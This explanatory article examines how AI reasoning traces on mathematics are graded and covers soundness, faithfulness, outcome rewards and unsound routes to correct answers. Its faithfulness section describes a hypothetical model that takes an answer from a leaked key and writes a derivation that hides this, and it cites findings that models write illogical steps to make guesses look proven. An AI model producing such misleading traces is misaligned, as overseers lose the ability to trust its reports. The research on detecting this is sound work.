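# Judging the intermediate steps of AI mathematical reasoning

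## What a reasoning trace is and why answers came to be graded instead

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that an AI model produces on the way to an answer. On a mathematics problem, it can include calculations, restatements of the question, checks, and approaches that the model starts and then drops. Judging the steps differs from judging the answer, because a trace with wrong steps can still end in the right answer, and even correct steps may not be what produced the answer.

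The models that write these traces are now very good at mathematics. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.6% on MathArena, a set of tests based on recent research papers. They estimate a score of 17.6% for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

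### One token at a time

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a small unit of text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits, a symbol. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If q is the question and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens that follow it, the probability of the whole output is

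P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) · P(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working before its reply.

Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a sample problem from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers. The trace might go like this:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21

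This is Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the remainder 147, and the same holds at each later step, so the last non-zero remainder is the greatest common divisor. When the model starts the second line, the 147 from the first line is already part of its input, which is most of the reason written working helps. A model that answers in a single pass "has to get everything right on ...", as Anthropic puts it.

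Nothing in this loop checks the arithmetic. The model writes 147 because its training made 147 a probable continuation. It could write a wrong remainder just as easily, and that remainder would become input for every later line. The final answer, 21, also doesn't have to come from the lines above it. The question is still in the input when the model produces the answer, and the same pair of numbers may have appeared in its training data.

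The boundary between trace and answer is also made of tokens. According to *Reasoning Parser*, a documentation page for LightLLM, which is software that runs open models, DeepSeek-R1 outputs its reasoning, a closing marker and the final answer in one stream, and the software then splits the stream at the marker. A programmer's blog post of August 2026, *what is reasoning*, describes a tool called DwarfStar that turns thinking off by putting the closing marker into the text in advance, so that the model continues as if the thinking were already over.

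Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI. Even easy problems can take many tokens. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a Gemini model solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 used 886 thinking tokens, more than half of the exchange's 1,525 tokens. In another sample for the same equation, a summary of the thinking shows the model factoring the quadratic, then checking the root with the quadratic formula, by completing the square, and by substituting −2 back in.

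Anyone grading a trace must first divide it into steps, and there is no natural place to divide it. Simple rules can be used, such as one step per sentence or per blank line, but *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), warns that the size of the steps then depends on the format of the text the model learned from. Some researchers therefore have another language model divide the trace. The divisor trace above has three steps if each line counts as one, but a grader could also fairly count the quotient and remainder on each line separately, which gives six. A figure like "95% of steps correct" therefore means little without a definition of a step.

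### What an outside grader gets to see

The raw trace is the text the model generated before its reply. A summary retells the raw trace in fewer words. The written solution is the finished argument in the reply, and it may differ considerably from the trace. For example, a model can try four methods, find that three fail, and present the fourth as if it were the original plan.

For the leading models of late 2026, an outside grader can see the written solution and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, but the companies keep the raw traces. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought of any Claude model, and its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Fable 5.2 may also refuse a request to copy its reasoning into the reply. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra and supplies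 a summary only to developers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes a similar arrangement, with the final output by default, optional summaries, and an encrypted record of the reasoning that only Google can read.

Labels for reasoning traces need careful reading. Google Cloud says Agent Studio users can view "the full thinking process", but further down describes the same feature as a summarized thought process.

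Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). So a paper that quotes raw Claude traces is probably either about an old model or written by people with inside access.

The companies are worried at least partly about distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that new limits on how developers may edit a conversation around a block of reasoning are meant to protect against distillation, and OpenAI has comparable safeguards. Anthropic is vaguer about its reason for the summaries and mentions only preventing misuse.

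Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a field that contains the model's chain of thought, next to the field with the answer. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host them should pass on the raw trace, but notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. However, the models with readable traces are weaker at mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues place the best open model 26 percentage points behind GPT-6.1 Sol.

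A grader could probably use the summary to get a rough idea of which method the model tried, but it is a poor substitute for the raw trace when checking steps. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries and is meant to keep the key ideas, so it may leave out a mistake that was in the raw trace. A reader who finds a mistake in the summary also cannot tell which of the two models made it.

### Why benchmarks check the answer

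A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare models. On most mathematics benchmarks, only a short final answer is graded, such as a number or a formula, and the reasoning before it is ignored. This is practical because a program can extract the answer and compare it with the reference answer, so grading thousands of replies takes little extra work. Textbooks, competitions and research papers also contain many problems with definite answers. Finally, graders are more likely to agree on whether a short answer is correct than on whether a line missing from a proof is a gap or too obvious to need stating.

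The same quantity can be written in many forms (½, 0.5, sin 30°), so the checker has to recognise equivalent expressions. MathArena first used a symbolic algebra program, which became unreliable as the answers grew more complicated, and its maintainers replaced it with a language model in August 2026. Dekoninck and colleagues ran this new judge over all their earlier answer-based tests and found that it agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. That is a very good figure, but the task is narrow, because the judge only compares two expressions and does not assess the mathematics that led to either of them.

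Proofs are harder to grade than short answers. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that grading proofs often takes human experts, who are slow and expensive, and that language models that grade proofs can be biased, for instance in favour of their own writing. Anyone who wanted to test dozens of models on hundreds of problems every few months therefore had a strong incentive to choose problems with short answers.

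Checking only the final answer passes any solution that reaches the correct one, even if the reasoning is incomplete. Suppose a model argues that 1071 and 462 are both divisible by 3 and by 7, and that their greatest common divisor is therefore 21. The divisibility claims are true, but they show only that 21 is *a* common divisor. The model doesn't show that there is no larger one, yet a final-answer benchmark gives it full credit.

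### The same check as a training signal

Once a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can use it to train models as well as to rank them. They do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The version relevant here requires many problems with known answers, but not worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because the software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. The program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt whose final answer matches the reference and 0 to the others. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

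A common form of the adjustment, for an attempt with reward R in a batch whose average reward is R̄, moves the model's parameters in the direction

(R − R̄) · Σₜ ∇ log P(xₜ | q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token of the attempt, and each term gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely. Say the model tries the divisor problem sixteen times and gets 21 in twelve of them. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to end in right answers become more frequent, including good ones like checking a result by a second method. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely this way.

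The weight is the same for every token in an attempt. If the incomplete argument about 3 and 7 is among the twelve, its faulty "therefore" gets the same weight as the second line of Euclid's algorithm in another attempt. Researchers call this an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. Like the benchmark, it does not detect bad steps, but training on it can also make the model more likely to repeat them.

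### Three reasons to read the steps

People who examine the steps as well as the answer want different things from the steps, and much confusion about "correct reasoning" comes from mixing up these aims.

Some want to certify a result, which means establishing whether a particular claim is true. They care only whether the finished argument holds, not how the model found it or whether it would succeed on a similar problem. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every inference of a proof, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several separate proof-checkers. The result was certified even though there is no version for human readers. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages before he gave up on it as an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero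 (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Others want to measure a model's ability, so they need to know how it will do on other problems. The steps help because they show whether the method will work there too. In the example above, if 1386 replaces 462, both numbers are still divisible by 3 and 7 and the shortcut still gives 21, but the greatest common divisor is now 63. A grader who had read the first solution would have expected this error. Occasional grading errors do little harm for this purpose as long as they do not favour one model over another, but the grading must take little enough effort to repeat across many problems.

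Still others want to learn how the model works, and read the trace as evidence about the computation behind the answer. They need the trace to be faithful. Lee and Hockenmaier find that the word is used to mean either logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, or accurate about the model's internal reasoning process. Only the second sense helps here. It is also much harder to establish, especially from the summaries that companies release, because another model writes them. A model might remember from its training data that the answer is 21 and then write out Euclid's algorithm without a mistake. The calculation would prove the result, but it would mislead anyone who took it for an account of how the model got there.

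## Deciding what to ask of a trace: soundness, completeness, faithfulness and human endorsement

The sum of the first ten odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100, is enough to show how the good qualities of a trace can come apart. Here are four traces that end in the right answer:

- Trace A: There are ten terms. They are evenly spaced, so their mean is (1 + 19)/2 = 10. The sum is 10 × 10 = 100.
- Trace B: The first odd number is 1, the first two add up to 4, and the first three add up to 9. So the first n odd numbers add up to n². Here n = 10, so the sum is 100.
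- Trace C: There are twenty terms, and their mean is 5. The sum is 20 × 5 = 100.
- Trace D: The same words as Trace A, but from a model that would have answered 100 whatever it had written.

### Soundness and completeness

A step is sound if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and an argument is sound if every step it needs is sound. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) define a valid trace precisely enough to check line by line. They write each step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is the set of statements the step uses and i is the statement it adds. A trace is connected if every statement in each s comes from the problem or is the i of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s.

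In the last step of Trace A, s contains "there are ten terms" and "their mean is 10", and i is "the sum is 100". Both statements in s come from earlier steps, and i follows from them. The last step of Trace C passes too, because twenty numbers with a mean of 5 add up to 100. Trace C goes wrong earlier, where its count is twice the true value and its mean is half the true value, so the errors cancel.

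Trace B contains no false statement, but s contains only three cases, which aren't enough to establish i, a claim about every n. A pattern can fit the first five cases and fail on the sixth. If n points on a circle are joined in pairs by straight lines, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the first five values of n, which looks like doubling, but for six points it is 31. The square rule is true, and one more line would prove it. The odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the rule holds for n terms it also holds for n + 1.

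The missing line is a gap, meaning an inference that the argument needs but does not justify. An argument without gaps is complete. Trace B counts as unsound here because its whole argument depends on an inference it does not justify.

How much a writer may leave out depends on the reader. Trace A doesn't explain why the mean of evenly spaced numbers equals the mean of the first and last. Most readers know this, and the others can work it out by pairing 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on. Graders will disagree about whether such steps can be left out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a science dataset in which one research group marked steps like "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another marked them as unnecessary.

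### Soundness and reliance

A model relied on its trace if different lines would have led it to a different answer. Suppose that this was so for Traces A, B and C. The four traces then fall into the table like this:

| | The model relied on the trace | The model did not rely on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Trace A | Trace D |
| Unsound | Traces B and C | (none of the four) |

The words of Trace C would belong in the empty cell if the model already had 100 and chose a count and a mean to fit. A grader should suspect this because the two errors cancel so neatly.

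Traces A and D have the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading. Real traces give the reader more to go on, but perhaps not much more. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each step and had the model continue fifty times from that point, to see how often it still reached the same answer. In one geometry trace, two steps that checked for a possible error looked equally important. One made no difference, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The researchers also had other language models pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone. The capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data would allow.

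The same experiment hints at how common Trace D might be. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 61% of responses in thinking mode were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% when thinking was off. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each of the fifty continuations included fresh working, so a model that needs its working but nearly always does it well would give the same result. The finding shows that the particular steps written were often not decisive, but not that the model could have succeeded without any working.

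A model can also rely on a trace that is not faithful, in the sense of giving a true account of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can keep going only by adding a word to a whiteboard. The person depends completely on the whiteboard, but may do several calculations between words or write in a private code. In one example, a program writes every intermediate number 10 too high and subtracts the 10 when it reads the number back. The program relies on those numbers, but an outsider would misread all of them. Conversely, "I remember that this sum is 100" could be a faithful trace, though it contains no derivation for the model to rely on.

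### Criteria for a single step

The research literature has many more terms for the qualities of a step. Lee and Hockenmaier group them into four criteria, and the same simple arithmetic problem can show how a step fails each one.

| Criterion | A step meets it if | A line that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | it agrees with the problem as given | "The last term is 21." |
| Validity | it contains no error of inference or calculation | "The mean is (1 + 19)/2 = 5." |
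| Coherence | the earlier steps supply what it needs | "Now multiply by 10", when no earlier line explains the 10 |
| Utility | it helps to reach the correct answer | "19 is a prime number." |

Validity and coherence are easy to confuse. If someone deletes the first sentence of Trace A, the multiplication at the end is still valid, because a reader can work out that there are ten terms, but it is no longer coherent, because the trace doesn't explain where one of the tens comes from. Lee and Hockenmaier count a step as valid if the reader could eventually deduce it. By that generous definition, the square rule in Trace B is valid, and its gap counts only against coherence, which they consider the most subjective of the four criteria. A validity score alone may therefore miss the kind of fault that matters most in a proof.

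Utility has two versions. One is progress along a known solution. The other is the change in the chance of success:

utility of step a after text s = P(correct answer | s, a) − P(correct answer | s)

Du and colleagues use this difference, which they call "advantage", to measure a step's importance. In Trace C, after "there are twenty terms", a model that works out the mean properly will answer 200, so the chance of 100 is perhaps 5%. After "their mean is 5", it might be 95%. By this measure, the second error scores 90 percentage points and is probably the most useful step in any of the four traces. Real graders show the same weakness. Lee and Hockenmaier report that models trained to score utility were significantly worse at finding errors than models trained on validity labels.

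Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, use only two criteria in their grading system, ReasonEval. A step is valid if it has no mistake in calculation or logic, and redundant if it is valid but does nothing to solve the problem. For each step, a model estimates the probability that the step is positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no help) or negative (wrong). Then

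validity = P(positive) + P(neutral), and redundancy = P(neutral)

Suppose the model gives "19 is a prime number" probabilities of 0.04, 0.94 and 0.02. The line then scores 0.98 for validity and 0.94 for redundancy. "There are twenty terms" should get a validity score near zero. A whole solution gets the validity score of its worst step, which is sensible because one invalid inference can invalidate the whole argument. Neither score is designed to detect missing lines.

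Redundancy has proved much harder to judge than validity. Xia and colleagues measured how often an evaluator ranks a flawed solution below a clean one, where guessing would score 50%. Their largest evaluator scored 90.8% when the flaw was an invalid step and 62.7% when it was a redundant one. They attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy, and *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) likewise describes necessity as harder to define consistently than correctness. For example, adding up the ten odd numbers by hand after Trace A contributes nothing to the proof, but it is a sensible check for a model that sometimes miscounts.

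Papers also use the same name for different criteria. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) call a step coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it, which is closer to Lee and Hockenmaier's validity than to their coherence. Do and colleagues also score relevance, meaning whether the step addresses the problem, and they score both separately from correctness. When a solution to a grade-school problem had at least one wrong step, it still reached the right answer 52% of the time if all its steps were relevant and coherent, against 24% otherwise. The comparison rests on about fifty solutions, so the figures are imprecise, but it suggests that "coherent" and "correct" described different properties.

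### What papers mean by "faithful"

"Faithful" causes the most trouble of these words because Lee and Hockenmaier found it used with two meanings, which lead to opposite judgments of Traces C and D. Trace D is faithful in the sense of being logically consistent but not in the sense of accurately describing the model's process, and the reverse is true of Trace C.

The case for reserving "faithful" for a true account of how a model reached its answer goes back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and complain that many researchers confuse the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, keeps this distinction and calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since nobody can observe the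 model's decision process directly and the available substitutes can disagree. "Sound" already covers consistency, so using "faithful" for that too would blur the difference between a consistent trace and one that shows how the model reached its answer.

Some researchers require both properties at once. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its underlying computations mirror logical validity, and they try to build such a system. One model selects statements, and a second model draws an inference from those statements alone. The second model is never given the question, so it can't jump to the answer. Neither Trace C nor Trace D would be faithful under this definition.

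Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) measure the difference in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with arithmetic modulo 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Their consistency definition requires both the middle expression and the answer to be correct. For their intervention definition, they replace the 18 with a random number. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the middle expression, and if it stays at 96, the model was working straight from the start of the chain. A model could pass the consistency test perfectly and still ignore its middle step, as in Trace D. Models trained on clean chains did use the middle step, but when enough of the middle steps in the training data were wrong, the models learned to skip them.

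*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits reliance similarly. A trace is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model uses it. Trace D is sufficient but not necessary.

Other papers give a number for faithfulness that has little to do with either meaning. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for reasoning, convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, that roughly represents its meaning. Their "Faithfulness-Step" score is the average, over all steps, of

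(1 + cos(step, most similar sentence of the problem))/2

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A trace that did nothing except repeat the question would get a perfect score.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, define faithfulness as an accurate reflection of the model's computation, but score it from 1 to 5 by surface features. An explanation starts with one point and gains one each for sharing enough keywords with the question, containing the predicted answer, having enough overlap between consecutive steps, and including a word such as "because" or "therefore". Trace C could score 5 if its wording were slightly more repetitive, and traces A and D would necessarily tie. The small model they tested averaged 4.32, but this is almost no evidence about whether its explanations accurately reflected its computation.

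A model judge can also confuse the meanings of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its judge to decide whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning, but lists logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps among the signs that it does not. A judge following these instructions might mark Trace B as unfaithful because it jumps to the square rule, even though the model got its answer by making that jump. Readers need to check how each paper computed its faithfulness figures before comparing them.

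### Aligned reasoning and human approval

In AI safety, a system is aligned if it acts as people intend. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applies the word to the trace itself. It says that process supervision, which gives feedback on each step instead of only on the answer, trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", and it calls the result an "aligned chain-of-thought". In the accompanying paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue that this is safer because it rewards a good process directly instead of using outcomes as an imperfect proxy for it. They did not test this claim, because they trained models to score solutions but deliberately did not use those scores to train the model that writes them.

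"Alignment" can also mean only how closely the steps resemble a reference solution, which is what the "Reasoning Alignment" score of Golovneva and colleagues measures. If the reference looked like Trace A, the faulty Trace C would probably score better than a fully proved version of Trace B, because Trace C has the same layout as Trace A and nearly the same words.

Whether OpenAI's sense is a good criterion depends on what the humans endorsed. The labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. To join the main phase of the project, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on thirty screening problems, so they were good at the task but far from perfect. They judged whether steps were sound and useful, and were not asked whether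 the steps were faithful.

Under human endorsement, any labeller must give Traces A and D the same marks. Trace B could easily pass, because the square rule is true and helps reach the answer, which the labeller already knows is 100. A careful labeller would reject Trace C at its first line, but only because the error is so simple. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that, on harder problems, models used subtly illogical steps that made speculative answers look rigorously proven.

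Ordinary readers are in a worse position to judge a trace than trained labellers. In a user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants found long traces repetitive and overwhelming, and they checked different things. One examined the plan, another the key assumptions, and another the places where the model repeated itself. Two people who both approve a trace may therefore have approved different parts of it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also raises the concern that people rely too much on a well-structured explanation even when it is wrong.

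Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence from a trace on a grade-school problem, along with four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something else in place of the target sentence. The participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. However, they may have understood the mathematics and failed only to guess the model's habits. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me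 break this down step by step", which no reader would pick as a premise.

When competent people check short, explicit steps, their approval is good evidence that the steps are sound, and mathematicians have long checked proofs this way. But it is very weak evidence about the process that produced the text. When reasoning is described as "aligned", it therefore helps to know who approved it and what they were checking.

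### Whether it matters how the model found a proof

A trace does not need to be faithful to certify a result. If every line follows from the earlier ones and nothing is missing, the conclusion is true, even if the writer copied the proof, guessed it or worked backwards from the answer. Trace D therefore proves that the sum is 100 just as well as Trace A does. Human mathematicians rely on the same principle when they accept published proofs, which seldom include the false starts that led to them.

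The argument assumes that someone has checked every step. A reader who checks only a few lines of a long proof is trusting its source for the rest, so the source matters again. A model that already has the answer can write steps to fit it, and a reader can't tell from the correct answer that some of those steps are wrong.

The argument also supports conclusions only about the theorem, not about the model. Suppose the problem changes to 1 + 3 + … + 21. The method in Trace A gives 11 × 11 = 121, so a grader who knows that the model relied on it can expect the right answer. If the model had memorised 100, the same trace would not support that prediction. *Position* (2026) describes a measure of faithfulness based on this idea, in which researchers change the input in ways that should matter according to the trace and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. A faithful but unsound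 trace can be more useful for prediction than a sound but unfaithful one. If Trace C is faithful, the grader has learned that this model miscounts terms and will probably get similar sums wrong.

The same distinction applies to teaching. A student who wants to learn how to add odd numbers needs only a sound explanation, which Trace D provides. Xia and colleagues worry that wrong or redundant steps could mislead students. A developer who wants to correct the model needs a faithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists correction among the uses of an explanation, since the listener can find out what the explainer got wrong and fix it. If a developer changes "twenty terms" to "ten terms" but the model never used that line, the change improves the text but doesn't fix the cause of the mistake.

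Oversight depends on faithfulness most of all. Suppose a model found the answer 100 in a leaked answer key and then wrote out Trace A's derivation. The mathematics would be correct, but the trace wouldn't show an overseer that the answer came from the key. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats a trace as useful for monitoring only if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other combination of the two properties, because the judge will act on it.

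None of this requires a complete record of what happened inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation of such a system will ever exist, and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. For instance, a grader who wants to predict the model's answer to the longer sum mainly needs to know whether that answer depends on the number of terms the model counted.

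## How a correct answer comes out of unsound reasoning

An unsound correct solution has the right final answer but a serious error or gap in its reasoning. Many papers call it a false positive because it passes a check of the final answer. Some of these solutions are one line short of a proof, while others contain no argument.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified solutions with unsound reasoning by how they still reached the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an outcome reward and collected four responses to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then read the responses, marked the unsound ones and revised the list. The final classification had 131 cases in six types.

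### Six routes to the right answer

The most common route, with 34 cases, was to use a rule without checking that it applies. Suppose the problem is to find the positive solution of x² = 2x. A model might divide both sides by x and get x = 2, without checking that x is not 0. The answer is still correct because the problem rules out 0. If the problem had been to find all solutions, the same working would have missed x = 0.

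In 22 cases, a wrong method happened to give the correct answer. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2. Some contest questions add to these coincidences by asking for m + n, where m/n is a probability. Mang and colleagues mention a solution that finds 9/20 when the true probability is 7/22, but still gives the correct answer because m + n is 29 for both fractions.

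One of their longer examples involves a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model counted each movement as a whole round, so it undid six movements, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return the point to where it was. If the question had specified four rounds, the same mistake would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong.

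Another 21 solutions generalised from a few cases, as Trace B did when it inferred the square rule from three sums. Larger models do this too. One problem is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers similar to Pascal's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet found that rows 1 and 21 gave the same digit and claimed, without proof, that the pattern repeats. It does, because the sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2. The last digits of the sum and the row number therefore determine all later digits, and rows 1 and 21 match in both.

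In 18 cases, the model made an assumption that turned out to be true. For example, when asked for the largest area of a triangle with perimeter 12, it might assume that the triangle is equilateral and answer 4√3. No other triangle with that perimeter has a larger area, but the solution doesn't show this.

In 15 cases, the error did not affect the answer. For example, a model finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|.

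The last 21 cases are what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the correct result appears without a derivation. One solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. Another response combines three of the six routes. The task is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a given equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then gives the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where it came from. It then checks the pair only for n = 1 and makes a calculation error while arguing that there are no others.

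Different models can also reach the same answer by different unsound routes. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab, and the answer is one. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair by trial, tried some others without success and declared it unique. GPT-5 ignored a case in which a denominator could be zero, and o4-mini made a mistake in a substitution. A sound proof needs only the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), and these lower bounds multiply to 32ab. Each bracket must then equal its lower bound, which happens only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

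The routes are not equally serious. One extra line would fix many of the unchecked preconditions, and a lenient marker might not deduct anything for them. But digit cancelling can't be fixed, and a model that does it will get most similar questions wrong.

### Where an underived answer comes from

Miracle steps are the hardest to explain, because the working does not lead to the answer. Mang and colleagues tested whether their model could produce answers without any working by making it output only a final answer. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each token, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of unsound solution.

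Blind guessing would do much worse, even with 64 guesses per problem. One of the benchmarks was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for US high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

Mang and colleagues think memorisation is an important part of the explanation. Qwen3 came out more than a year after the 2024 AIME, so its training data could have contained the questions and answers. A model might remember an answer without being able to derive it, and then give that answer when its working fails.

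They consider three other explanations and find each insufficient. One is that the problems are simple enough to answer at sight. They think this unlikely because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones even with reasoning. Their own human labels cast doubt on this argument for OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, where at least 59% of the responses from this model and a second version that they trained with marking schemes had the right answer. Another explanation is lucky guessing. They argue that the range of possible answers is too wide for that, which is convincing for blind guesses.

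Their case against approximation, where a model uses cues in the question to narrow down the answer, is weaker. They point out that the candidates vary widely and depend on the problem, and that the model did about as well on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas. But the candidates they list look much like educated guesses, which a model could make without having seen the question in training. One AIME question is about a game with up to 2024 tokens, and its candidates include 1012, 506, 1518 and 675, which are a half, a quarter, three quarters and roughly a third of 2024. The right answer, 809, is about two fifths of 2024. Another question is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. Twelve of its thirteen listed candidates are multiples of 13, including the right answer, 468.

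Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a better example of probable recall in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. An AIME question defines a sum over pairs of subsets and asks for the last three digits of p + q, where p/q is the ratio of two such sums in lowest terms. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote seven headed steps about what it was going to calculate, calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. The full value of p + q is 20,426,245, and a rough estimate would not give its last three digits. Luck is still possible, because a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right and the researchers sampled up to 256 attempts at a problem.

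So memorisation probably explains some miracle steps, and educated guessing explains others. The comparison of 83% with 63% can't distinguish between them, because models would also reach more correct answers without deriving them on problems whose answers are easy to guess. The comparison may also rest on very few cases. If it uses the 21 miracle steps in the taxonomy, the difference is about four of them. Mang and colleagues accept that their evidence for memorisation is only correlational.

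### Programs that search instead of arguing

A model can also write a program to find the answer and have a computer run it. This prevents arithmetic slips, but the program may contain very little mathematics. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted Python programs from five models into six types. Three types use a mathematical idea, either by calling a library function, by writing the equivalent of one from scratch, or by applying basic operations directly. The other three do not:

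- A brute-force program tries every possible value.
- A disorganised program mixes steps that don't fit together.
- A "no logic" program returns a result without calculating it, such as a line that sets x to 6 with the comment that 6 is the least common multiple of 3 and 2.

The researchers labelled 300 programs by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. It agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, so the shares below are approximate. On the harder part of a set of grade-school problems, brute force made up 20% of GPT-4's programs and 26% of those from Llama 3.1, a small open model. "No logic" programs made up 16% of the output of StarCoder2, another open model. The newer GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 used the three weak types less, in 14% and 7% of their programs respectively. When the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and StarCoder2 on MATH500, a set of high-school competition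 problems, the share of programs with library calls halved and the share of brute-force and "no logic" programs doubled.

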